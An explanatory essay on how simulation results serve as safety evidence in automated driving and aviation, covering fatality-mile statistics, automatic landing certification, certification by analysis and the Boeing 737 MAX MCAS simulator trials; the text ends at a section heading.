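# Simulation results as safety evidence in automated driving and aviation, and what they imply for AI agent ecosystems

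## Why rare accidents push safety assessment towards simulation

Using simulation as safety evidence means running a computer model of a vehicle, an aircraft or a whole traffic system and using the results to argue that the real thing is safe enough to use. Aviation authorities have accepted such evidence for decades, including for automatic landing and collision avoidance. Vehicle regulators began to accept it much later, and the most recent example is the United Nations rules on automated driving of June 2026. AI developers have also begun to simulate how their models will behave once people are using them, and some researchers simulate whole populations of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own and interact with other such programs). Nobody has settled how far to trust those predictions. Aviation and automated driving are sensible places to look for an answer, because both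 fields have had real accidents to check their simulations against.

Both fields turned to simulation mostly because serious accidents are so rare. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, puts deaths on American roads at 36,640 for the year, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a car covering 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,500 years to reach one death. A developer who wants to show by test driving that a new kind of car is safer therefore has to wait for events that hardly ever happen.

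### Counting miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, each independent of the others. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the developer needs a clean record so long that a car with rate $\lambda$ would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

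$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{\lambda}.$$

The best-known use of this calculation is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. With $\lambda = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, the required distance is about 275 million miles. Their binomial formula treats each mile as a separate trial, which makes no difference at rates this low. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's whole fleet had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles between 2009 and 2015, roughly half a percent of it.

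The 95% confidence level means that a car with a fatality rate above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safe. A car whose true rate is exactly at the limit could still pass, and it would then kill three people, on average, in its next 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) concludes more generally that operational testing alone cannot give confidence about a period of future operation longer than the test.

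The figure of 275 million miles is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. With one death during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a car would have to drive to show that it is better than human drivers, if its true death rate is 20% lower. It would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of detecting the difference and 11 billion for an 80% chance, and the hundred cars would take 518 years to drive the 11 billion. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a stricter version of the no-deaths calculation, with a lower target rate and a safety factor of two, and gets 844 million miles.

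*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the billion-mile estimates rely on a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crash counts are low. This does little to weaken RAND's 5-billion-mile estimate, because that example implies about 43 deaths and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only for counts above 30. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile estimate, which doesn't use a Gaussian.

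The problem largely disappears for more common events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that meeting the human benchmark would take only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Operating data now support such comparisons. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxi company Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Drivers at the national average would have caused about half a death over that distance, which is too few for a comparison of fatality rates.

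Aviation engineers had faced the problem earlier. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that classical statistical methods demand exorbitant amounts of testing. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) notes that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours takes a multiple of a billion test hours. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of continuous running for one machine.

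Using more cars would shorten the test. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) points out that 10,000 vehicles would cover the distance in six weeks, but putting that many vehicles on public roads is already deployment, so it can't serve as a test beforehand. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a compromise: the operator starts small and uses each period of safe operation to justify a larger one. This limits the harm from a bad design, but someone still has to decide to allow the first few vehicles on the road.

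### What a software update does to the record

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is close to RAND's number but isn't the test RAND described. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its cars drive in a handful of cities, whereas the national death rate covers every kind of road. Developers also keep changing the software, so the miles may not all come from the same system. Waymo itself calls the data "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

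*Certified Control* (2021) treats statistical evidence from earlier driving as invalid once the code changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) takes a less strict position. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits those beliefs.

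In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% sure before any road testing that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The car then needs 69 million clean miles to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the developer releases a new version and the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, the old miles carry over in full and the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the new version has to drive another 19 million clean miles. At 80%, it has to drive 170 million, more than the old version needed.

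That surprising last result comes from the least favourable case, in which the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is right at the limit. The old version would very likely have a clean record in that case, however many miles it drove, so only miles driven by the new version can rule the case out. For the hundred-car fleet, offsetting even one percentage point of doubt about one update takes 19 million miles, or about ten months of driving.

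The strict position therefore seems too strong for a trivial change, but the graded answer only helps if the 99% comes from a source other than road driving. Running both versions through the same simulated situations is an obvious candidate.

Moving a car to a new place affects the safety evidence in the same way as changing the car. Zhao and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a vehicle tested in one city and deployed in another. A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A clean record in one part of that domain is weak evidence about the rest.

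### What simulation adds, and three ways to use it

A *Monte Carlo simulation* runs a model many times, with inputs such as wind or the speed of an oncoming car drawn at random from stated distributions, and counts how often some outcome occurs. Running enough simulations to learn anything about rare accidents generally requires *fast-time simulation*, which runs faster than real time, with models in place of people. In *human-in-the-loop simulation*, real pilots, controllers or drivers take part, so an hour of traffic takes an hour to simulate and the sample is again small.

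Fast-time simulation can cover far more miles than road testing. Zhao and colleagues put Waymo's total in 2020 at more than 10 billion simulated miles, compared with about 20 million on the road. Simulation also lets the analyst skip the miles in which nothing dangerous happens. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 miles. To show that it leads to fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the analyst can start every run at the dangerous moment and show that fewer than about one run in 900 ends in a death. By the formula above, that takes about 2,750 runs without a death, instead of 275 million miles.

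A clean record in simulation puts an upper limit on the accident rate only for the simulated car among simulated road users, and the "once in 100,000 miles" figure still has to come from real traffic. The model therefore needs *validation*, which means checking its outputs against measurements of the real thing, for a stated use. The use matters because a model that predicts braking distances well may predict cyclists' behaviour badly. Nobody can directly check a simulated rate of fatal accidents without a large number of real fatal accidents, so validators check the model's parts and its predictions of more common events, and use the results to argue that the model is accurate for rare ones.

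How much validation a simulation needs depends on what it is used for. Finding faults requires the least. An engineer can run a car through thousands of simulated lane changes, find one in which it brakes too late, and repeat it on a test track. If the fault turns out to come from the simulation and not the car, the engineer has lost only an afternoon. But a search that finds no faults proves little, because the simulation may leave out whatever would have caused a failure.

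More depends on the model when a developer uses simulation alongside physical tests to support an argument, because the tests check the model only at some points and the simulation covers the conditions in between. Zhao and colleagues list simulation among the possible sources of an assessor's confidence before road testing. By their figures, an assessor who starts out 10% sure of the hundredfold improvement needs 476 million clean miles, compared with 69 million for the earlier assessor, who was 90% sure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount. But an assessor who trusts a bad simulation gets the same reduction of about 400 million miles.

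The most demanding use of simulation is to replace a physical test, with the authority accepting the simulated result and never asking for the flight or the track run. There is then no later measurement to reveal an error in the model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that testing a complete system this way may be feasible if the simulation is realistic and there is high confidence in it. A reader can't tell from a total of simulated miles alone which of these uses the developer had in mind, and the total means something different for each.

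### Accidents per hour, or safer than the alternative

How accurate the simulation model must be also depends on the kind of claim. An absolute claim gives a rate, such as accidents per flight hour or per million miles. A relative claim compares two rates, for example by stating that a new system has half the accident rate of the old one. Relative claims are often easier to defend from a simulation, because an error that changes both rates by the same factor cancels out in the ratio.

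In an invented example, 20 pedestrians step out in front of a car per million miles, 10 by day and 10 at night. Human drivers hit 2% of them by day and 8% at night. An automated vehicle hits 0.5% by day and 4.5% at night. The first row of the table gives the true collision rates, and the other rows give the output of three faulty simulations.

| Collisions per million miles | Human driver | Automated vehicle | Ratio |
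|---|---|---|---|
| Real roads | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model with half the pedestrians missing, day and night alike | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Model with all the night-time pedestrians missing | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Model in which the vehicle's sensors work as well at night as by day | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the simulation leaves out half the pedestrians evenly, it halves both collision rates and their ratio stays correct. Under a limit of 0.3 collisions per million miles, though, the vehicle would pass in simulation and fail on the road. Leaving out night driving changes the two rates by different factors, because the automated vehicle's advantage is smaller in the dark. The sensor error changes only one rate, which makes the ratio five times too favourable. An error therefore cancels only when it multiplies both rates by the same number. Errors in how often dangerous situations arise have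 a fair chance of doing so, but errors in how the new system perceives or reacts mostly don't, and those are the parts of the model with the least experience behind them.

Comparisons of real data can also have one-sided errors. Human drivers fail to report many crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor contact. Waymo therefore adjusts the human figure for injury crashes, using an estimate that 32% go unreported, and calculates that its own cars have 82% fewer such crashes. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. The 82% figure depends on a national estimate that, as Waymo acknowledges, may not fit the cities where it operates.

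A claim that a fleet is safer than human drivers also depends on the human death rate, which can change. According to NHTSA, the US rate was 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. To show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate, a fleet would need 217 million miles without a death using the 2021 rate, and 272 million using the 2025 rate. The same fleet with 250 million such miles would therefore pass against the 2021 rate and fall short against the 2025 rate.

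An authority that has fixed a maximum accident rate in advance needs an absolute rate, so a ratio alone is not enough. It can sometimes get the absolute rate by multiplying the simulated ratio by a measured rate for the old system. In the table, 0.50 times the real human rate of 1.0 gives the right answer even though the model leaves out half the pedestrians. This works only if the old system exists and somebody has counted its accidents, which rules out operations that nobody has run before.

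## Simulated landings in the certification of automatic landing systems

Authorities set an absolute limit in advance on how often an automatic landing may miss the intended touchdown area. Automatic landing systems let airliners land in fog that hides the runway from the pilots until the last moment. In Europe, makers follow *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), part of the all-weather specifications of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 20-191, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, describes a very similar method. Both allow about one landing in a million to touch down too short, too long or too far to the side. The maker shows that its system meets this limit by simulating landings and then flying a much smaller number of real ones.

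### Where the aeroplane may touch down

EASA sets two maximum probabilities for each way a landing can go wrong. The *average risk* applies when weight, wind, guidance signals and all other factors vary as they would in service. The *limit risk* applies when one factor stays at its worst permitted value and the rest vary as usual. Distances along the runway start at the threshold, where the part usable for landing begins.

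| Event | Average risk | Limit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m (200 ft) past the threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown more than 823 m (2,700 ft) past the threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | does not apply |
| Touchdown more than 914 m (3,000 ft) past the threshold | does not apply | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m (70 ft) from the centreline of a 45 m (150 ft) runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
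| Load on the structure above its design limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine casing or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An aeroplane can land outside the first four limits without crashing. A wheel 70 feet from the centreline still has 5 feet of runway beside it, and an aeroplane that lands 190 feet past the threshold is also on the runway. But a wing tip touching the ground is itself an accident, which is presumably why its limit is ten times stricter.

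An average alone could hide a high risk in rare conditions. Suppose that one landing in a thousand takes place with the aeroplane's centre of gravity at its rearmost limit, and that only those landings ever come down short. An average risk of one in a million would then allow one in a thousand of those landings to come down short, whereas the limit risk allows only one in 100,000. For wind, EASA replaces the fixed figure with one that depends on how often such winds occur at landing.

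EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* also requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. The manufacturer can't lower the calculated risk by including landings that the system doesn't make, so the risk allowed per automatic landing stays the same even if an airline uses the system for only one landing in a hundred.

### The wind and the radio beam

The maker needs a model of the aeroplane itself, including how it flies close to the ground and how the landing gear behaves. The authorities publish models of the disturbances. In one of the FAA's three wind models, the average wind speed $u$ at a height of $z$ metres is

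$$u = U\,(0.43 \log_{10} z + 0.57),$$

where $U$ is the wind speed at 10 metres. If $U$ is 20 knots, the wind is 28.6 knots at 100 metres and 11.4 knots at one metre. An aeroplane landing into that wind loses about 17 knots of headwind on the way down, and the system has to respond before the aeroplane sinks too fast. Random horizontal gusts come on top, with a standard deviation of 15% of $U$, or 3 knots here.

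Each simulated landing draws its own $U$ from a distribution of winds at landing, which for this model comes from about 2,000 reports from UK airlines' worldwide operations. That is too few to show directly how strong a one-in-a-million wind is. The other two models differ on gusts. For the same average wind, vertical gusts are 41% weaker in model C than in model A. Model C came from simulator tests in which pilots flew by a *head-up display* (guidance projected into the pilot's view ahead), but the FAA also allows its use for other landing systems. Using a different approved wind model could presumably change the estimated probability of a rare accident noticeably for the same aeroplane.

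Most automatic landings use the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams from the ground. The *localiser* marks the runway's centreline and the *glide path* marks the descent, normally at 3 degrees. EASA's *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022) gives the errors to simulate. For the better installations, the localiser's sideways error at the threshold has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and the glide path angle has a standard deviation of 2.5% of its normal value, or 0.075 degrees. Rapid random noise makes both beams waver. EASA advises against relying on results from these models above 500 feet.

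The maker also simulates faults in which a beam drifts at a steady rate until the ground monitor reacts. With the best class of localiser, the beam can move 6 metres before it crosses the alarm threshold, and the alarm takes another 2 seconds. The maker must look for the start time and drift rate that push the aeroplane furthest off course.

### Reaching one in a million

By the clean-record formula, a Monte Carlo simulation would need 3 million runs without a short landing to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in a million. Another method needs fewer simulated landings. It fits a curve to the touchdown points and calculates the probability of rare cases from the curve's tail.

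The FAA uses a hypothetical aeroplane that touches down on average 1,500 feet past the threshold, with a scatter that a Gaussian (bell) curve with a standard deviation of 220 feet can bound. Writing $\Phi$ for the probability below a given point on the standard Gaussian curve,

$$P(\text{short}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{200-1500}{220}\right) = \Phi(-5.91) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-9},$$

$$P(\text{long}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1500-2700}{220}\right) = \Phi(-5.45) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-8}.$$

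The aeroplane easily meets both limits, provided the curve has at least as much probability in its tails as the true distribution.

The FAA uses this curve to check faults in satellite-based guidance. Suppose an undetected error puts the aeroplane 10 metres too low. By simple geometry, on a 3-degree path the touchdown point moves 626 feet towards the threshold, and the chance of landing short rises to about 1 in 900. The maker may multiply that chance by the chance that the monitors miss an error of that size, which is at most about 1 in 1,600 for a satellite fault in the FAA's example. The result is about 7 in 10 million, well below the limit of 1 in 100,000 for such faults. The maker has to repeat the calculation for every size of error and can't lower the result to account for how rarely faults occur.

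Another way to reach the tail is to steer the simulation towards it. *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System for a General Aviation Aircraft* (Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel, 2016) does this for a light aircraft at the Technical University of Munich. Its method, *subset simulation*, starts with 500 ordinary runs and picks out the worst tenth. It then generates 500 new runs at least as bad as those, picks out the worst tenth again, and continues. After six steps, the runs represent landings of roughly one-in-a-million severity. The calculation takes a few thousand runs and has a typical error of 35%. Ordinary Monte Carlo would need about 8 million runs to reach the same precision.

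Mumm and colleagues found that the bank angle at touchdown exceeded 3.6 degrees only once in a million landings, against their limit of 5 degrees. However, they had capped the average wind at 5 knots and had not yet included uncertainty in the aerodynamics. Their estimate of how often such large bank angles occur may be quite accurate for the model they ran, but it doesn't yet apply to an aeroplane that has to land in a 15-knot crosswind. They planned further studies with stronger winds.

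Neither shortcut helps much when a pilot lands by hand with a head-up display, because every simulated landing takes a real pilot's time. The FAA applies the same touchdown limits to these systems but typically expects only 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones. A thousand landings without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the risk of failure is below about 3 in 1,000. Where wind is the most critical factor, EASA accepts 80 simulator approaches with wind at the limit from eight directions, as long as the pilots abandon no more than a fifth of them. These approaches are a stress test and don't measure a one-in-a-million risk.

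### What a hundred test landings can confirm

Engineers validate the simulation with flight tests, typically about 100 landings according to EASA. The FAA wants the aircraft to carry instruments that record its path, speed, sink rate and touchdown point, along with the wind. Engineers then compare the real touchdown points with the simulated ones. They also compare the record of a real landing, moment by moment, with a simulation of that landing.

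Suppose that 100 test landings of the FAA's hypothetical aeroplane produce exactly the predicted average of 1,500 feet and standard deviation of 220 feet. The standard error of the average is $220/\sqrt{100} = 22$ feet, so the 95% range for the true average is about 1,456 to 1,544 feet. The 95% range for the true standard deviation is about 193 to 256 feet. A hundred landings would therefore clearly show the error in a simulation that put the average touchdown point 150 feet off or halved the scatter.

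The tail is much less certain, even if the Gaussian shape is right. At the unfavourable end of both ranges, with an average of 1,544 feet and a standard deviation of 256 feet, the chance of a long landing is about 3 in a million, which is over the limit and more than 100 times the original estimate. The test landings can't estimate this chance precisely enough, so the simulation has to.

The test landings provide even less information about the shape of the tail. Suppose one landing in 10,000 meets a condition that the simulation leaves out, such as an odd gust over a particular hillside, and half of those landings run long. The true risk is then 50 in a million, fifty times the limit. There is a 99% chance that none of the 100 test landings meets the condition, in which case their average and standard deviation would show no sign of the problem. Without a model, 100 landings inside the limits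 show only that the risk is below about 3%.

The moment-by-moment comparison helps somewhat, because it tests the causes of a bad landing. If the simulated aeroplane responds to a measured gust as the real one did, there is some reason to trust its response to a stronger gust. The comparison gives no information about a gust that nobody has put into the model.

### When the wind doesn't blow hard enough

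The FAA typically expects a system to cope with at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. Test crews are supposed to fly at the full wind limits used in the simulation, but winds that strong may not occur during testing. Both authorities therefore accept at least four landings at no less than 80% of the wind limit. For a 15-knot crosswind limit, that means landing in at least 12 knots, with simulation providing the evidence for the remaining 3.

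The main worry about those 3 knots is that the system might run out of control authority. If the rudder used 75% of its travel at 12 knots, it would need about 94% at 15 knots even if the demand grew only in proportion to the wind, leaving little for gusts. The FAA therefore requires a best effort to reach the full limit and a system that is robust near it.

Under EASA's definition of robust, the four landings must have satisfactory margins in performance and in *authority*, the amount of control the system has left. The simulation must match the landings well, although EASA may accept a match for only some of them if the margins are good. The aircraft's weight and balance must be close to the combination that makes strong wind hardest to handle. A simulation at the full wind limit must also still show some margin.

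EASA allows the manufacturer some choice in how it measures the wind. In a hypothetical landing, the average wind is 10 knots and gusts add 4. Adding half the gust to the wind reported by air traffic control gives 12 knots, while adding the largest recorded gust gives 14. The aircraft's own 20-second average gives 10, unless extra credit is given for gusts stronger than those simulated. The same landing could therefore count towards a 15-knot limit under the first two methods but not the third.

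Aeroplanes land faster at high airports because the air is thinner. Both authorities publish a table limiting how far above the test altitude a simulation can extend an approval, and the margin shrinks as altitude increases. Test landings at 1,000 feet above sea level, combined with a validated simulation, can support approval for airports up to 6,000 feet. Tests at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000 feet, and tests at 9,000 feet up to 10,000 feet. From 11,000 feet upwards, the authorities give no credit for simulation. Validating the simulation at the test altitude typically takes 10 to 15 landings.

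### Why the authorities accept the extrapolation

As with cars, testing alone would take far too long. At ten landings a day, 3 million landings would take more than 800 years. That alone wouldn't make the simulation trustworthy, but landing is also unusually well suited to simulation. It is short, it follows a fixed path, and physics governs most of it. Engineers can measure the aerodynamics, the landing gear and the radio beams separately. They can also run the actual control logic in the simulation, and Mumm and colleagues assumed no uncertainty in that part.

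The approval also limits what the simulation has to cover. For low-visibility landings, the flight manual lists the wind limits used in the statistical analysis. EASA allows higher limits for approaches on which the pilots must see the runway from at least 200 feet up, provided they can rely on that view to notice a bad landing. The FAA requires that the aircraft can safely break off the landing at any point before touchdown. These protections make an error in the calculated tail less likely to cause deaths, though they don't make the calculation more accurate.

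Other experts can check the published models too. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2018-06(B)* (2022) records 252 comments on the draft specifications from manufacturers, national authorities and others, some of which corrected or added to the models. But when manufacturers share a model, a mistake that every reviewer misses could affect all their results in the same direction.

The reviewers also have to identify everything the model should include, such as the terrain before the runway. Many systems measure their height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground, so a step or slope just before the runway can make them level off at the wrong moment. Both authorities require makers to examine three difficult terrain profiles, including one with a 6-metre sea wall 60 metres before the runway threshold. EASA took these profiles from a survey of airports already used for automatic landing.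 The FAA also recommends checking the airports with irregular terrain where the aircraft will operate, and some of these airports need a separate evaluation for each aircraft type.

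## Calculation in place of flight tests, and the Boeing 737 MAX simulator trials

For automatic landing, the authorities publish the simulation method along with the requirement. For most other requirements, a manufacturer that wants to calculate a result instead of flying has to persuade the authority that the calculation is good enough. In this process, called *certification by analysis*, computed results replace some of the flight or structural tests normally used to show that an aircraft meets a requirement. The aircraft must be as safe as if the manufacturer had done the tests. *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (Padfield, van't Hoff and colleagues, 2023), a European project's guidance for helicopters, quotes the governing rule that calculations must be "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". The FAA counts flight simulation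 as a form of calculation.

### Small changes to an aeroplane that has already flown

The usual example is an antenna on the roof of an airliner, under a streamlined cover called a *radome*. The applicant has to show that the radome won't make the aeroplane vibrate. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics notes in *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021) that EASA and the FAA have accepted airflow calculations as evidence of this. Companies have certified large antennas by analysis since the early 2000s, according to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (2025), by Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and other engineers from NASA, Airbus, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center.

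The aeroplane has already passed its flight tests without the radome, so the engineers' calculation only has to show that adding the radome doesn't disturb the air enough to invalidate those results. EASA decides case by case how far to extend this approach. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist there, told Button for *Flying digitally* (2022) that the agency looks at how much the structure, the controls and the operating range have changed since the certified version. It also considers its past experience with the applicant, and the software the applicant uses in place of physical tests.

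Calculation is much less reliable near a stall, where the air separates from the wing. Juan Alonso of Stanford University told Button that the usual airflow model's estimate of the wing's maximum lift can differ by 10% to 15% from that of a more detailed model. The lowest speed at which an aeroplane can fly is inversely proportional to the square root of maximum lift. A model that overestimates maximum lift by 10% therefore underestimates that speed by about 5%, giving 114 knots when the true figure is 120.

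Tests near a stall are also among the most dangerous. In 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled and crashed during a test of take-off with one engine at idle, killing all four people aboard. US investigators concluded that simulating the test beforehand could have shown that the target speed was too low. Simulation is thus most useful in roughly the conditions where the usual models are least accurate. Even a simulation too inaccurate to replace the test could have helped Gulfstream a good deal if it had warned the crew.

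### Inside and outside the tested conditions

Padfield and colleagues call the conditions in which test data support a model its *domain of validation*. Engineers interpolate between the tested points. The *domain of extrapolation* covers conditions outside that region where they still want to use the model's predictions. Those predictions are defensible only if the model's physical approximations still hold there.

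Their example is a helicopter that must be stable enough to fly on instruments. The manufacturer might test it at low and medium altitude and ask for credit for simulated flights at high altitude. At high Mach numbers, the rotor blades may stall rapidly, which changes how quickly the helicopter's pitching dies away. A model that omits this stall could match every low-altitude flight and still predict the high-altitude stability incorrectly.

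The guidance also separates four levels of *influence*, according to how much of the certification decision depends on the simulation.

| Influence | Use of the simulation | Flights still needed |
|---|---|---|
| De-risking | Prepares for the tests and reveals likely hazards | All the certification tests |
| Critical point analysis | Finds the most demanding conditions | Tests at those conditions |
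| Partial credit | Replaces some of the conditions or part of the requirement | Tests of the rest |
| Full credit | Replaces every certification flight for the requirement | Flights to validate the model |

A higher level of influence should mean more work on the model and its validation. But Padfield and colleagues recommend following the full process at every level where possible, because the level may change once the evidence is available. They also expect tighter tolerances when a prediction is close to a limit.

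When pilots fly the simulation, an accurate flight model isn't enough. Helicopters, for example, must be controllable near the ground in winds of at least 17 knots from any direction. To simulate this, the model has to capture how the main rotor's wake strikes the tail rotor, and the simulator may also need a finely textured image of the ground so the pilot can sense small movements. Padfield and colleagues therefore assess how the simulator feels to a pilot separately from how well the model predicts the helicopter's behavior.

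### Estimating the error where nobody has flown

*Uncertainty quantification* means working out how far a prediction might be from the truth, and why. Engineers start where they have measurements. The difference between a simulated value $S$ and a measured value $R$ includes errors in the inputs, the numerical solution and the measurement itself. If these are independent, with standard deviations $u_{\text{inp}}$, $u_{\text{num}}$ and $u_r$, their combined uncertainty is

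$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{inp}}^2 + u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_r^2}.$$

Suppose a simulation predicts a load of 105 units, a test measures 100, and the three uncertainties are 2, 1 and 2 units. The combined uncertainty is 3 units, so the model's equations probably overestimate the load by about 5 units, give or take 3. Engineers call this remaining error *model form uncertainty*, because it comes from equations that don't quite match reality.

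There is no $R$ outside the tested conditions, so engineers have to extrapolate their estimate of the model's error as well as the prediction. Bekemeyer and colleagues list this extrapolation as one of 21 sources of uncertainty for a radome. Another is the air pressure inside the radome, which is hard to establish, so engineers usually calculate the loads for the highest and lowest plausible values. Finally, they compare the total uncertainty with the safety margin. A predicted margin of 10% is reassuring if the uncertainty is 3%, but it provides almost no assurance if the uncertainty is 15%.

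NASA and the manufacturers have not finished this work. The NASA-sponsored *A Guide for Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (Mauery, Alonso and colleagues, 2021) sets out a separate development programme for uncertainty quantification. A year later, Alonso told Button that none of the research on model error was ready for use. Bekemeyer and colleagues have set a radome problem for other teams to practise on, with results due in January 2027. They leave open how much confidence authorities should require, because that needs further discussion with the authorities.

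Alonso argues that a simulation only has to be as good as the flight test it replaces, and flight tests have errors of their own. A reader whose letter appears in Aerospace America's *The limits of certification by analysis* is more sceptical, and considers results from simulations of complex, interacting physics closer to expert opinion. Alonso's standard seems reasonable, but it is harder to meet than it sounds, because a real aeroplane in flight responds even to effects that the engineers didn't think to include in the calculation. Bekemeyer and colleagues leave unknown effects off their list because manufacturers normally cover them with safety factors.

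### The failure that Boeing simulated

The same problem can arise in a simulator with real pilots, because engineers choose which failure the pilots face. Boeing's trials for the 737 MAX are the best-known example. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger it. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

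False sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aeroplanes crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people in all.

During development, Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS activation and had asked pilots to assess it in an engineering simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the trials in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing made the simulated stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The trim wheel beside the pilots turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing wanted to study pilots' response to the movement whatever its cause, so it didn't simulate a faulty sensor.

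On the real aeroplane, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also activated the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator trials included none of these warnings.

Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A hazard's rating determines how strict the design, procedure and training requirements are, so the trials had a lot of influence even though they didn't replace a flight test. In 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS for flight at lower speeds. Pilots tried the new version in the simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

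### Four seconds to respond

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser includes switching off the electric trim, which also stops MCAS.

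The FAA then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traced part of the reasoning to an assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds, taking one to recognise the fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would travel only about 1.1 degrees before the pilot intervened, which seemed easy to correct.

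Those times came from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and has to wait before correcting it, to imitate a pilot who doesn't know. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to use this waiting time to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. It found no studies to support the figures. A NASA study of airline pilots had measured substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

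On both accident flights, the first automatic movement lasted 9 or 10 seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, that is about 2.4 to 2.7 degrees, more than twice the distance in the four-second calculation.

### What the crews faced

On the Lion Air flight, the faulty left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker came on as the aeroplane lifted its nose for take-off, before MCAS became active. The crew was already dealing with conflicting airspeed and altitude readings when the stabiliser began to move. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but only partly for the last few.

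A different crew had faced the same fault on the aeroplane's previous flight and landed safely. The captain switched off the electric trim after several MCAS activations, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The expected action worked, but the crew took much longer to carry it out than Boeing had assumed.

The Ethiopian crew also appears to have switched off the electric trim, after MCAS had pushed the nose down twice. By then the aeroplane was badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. They appear, from the flight data, to have turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then moved the stabiliser again.

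### An accurate simulator and the wrong failure

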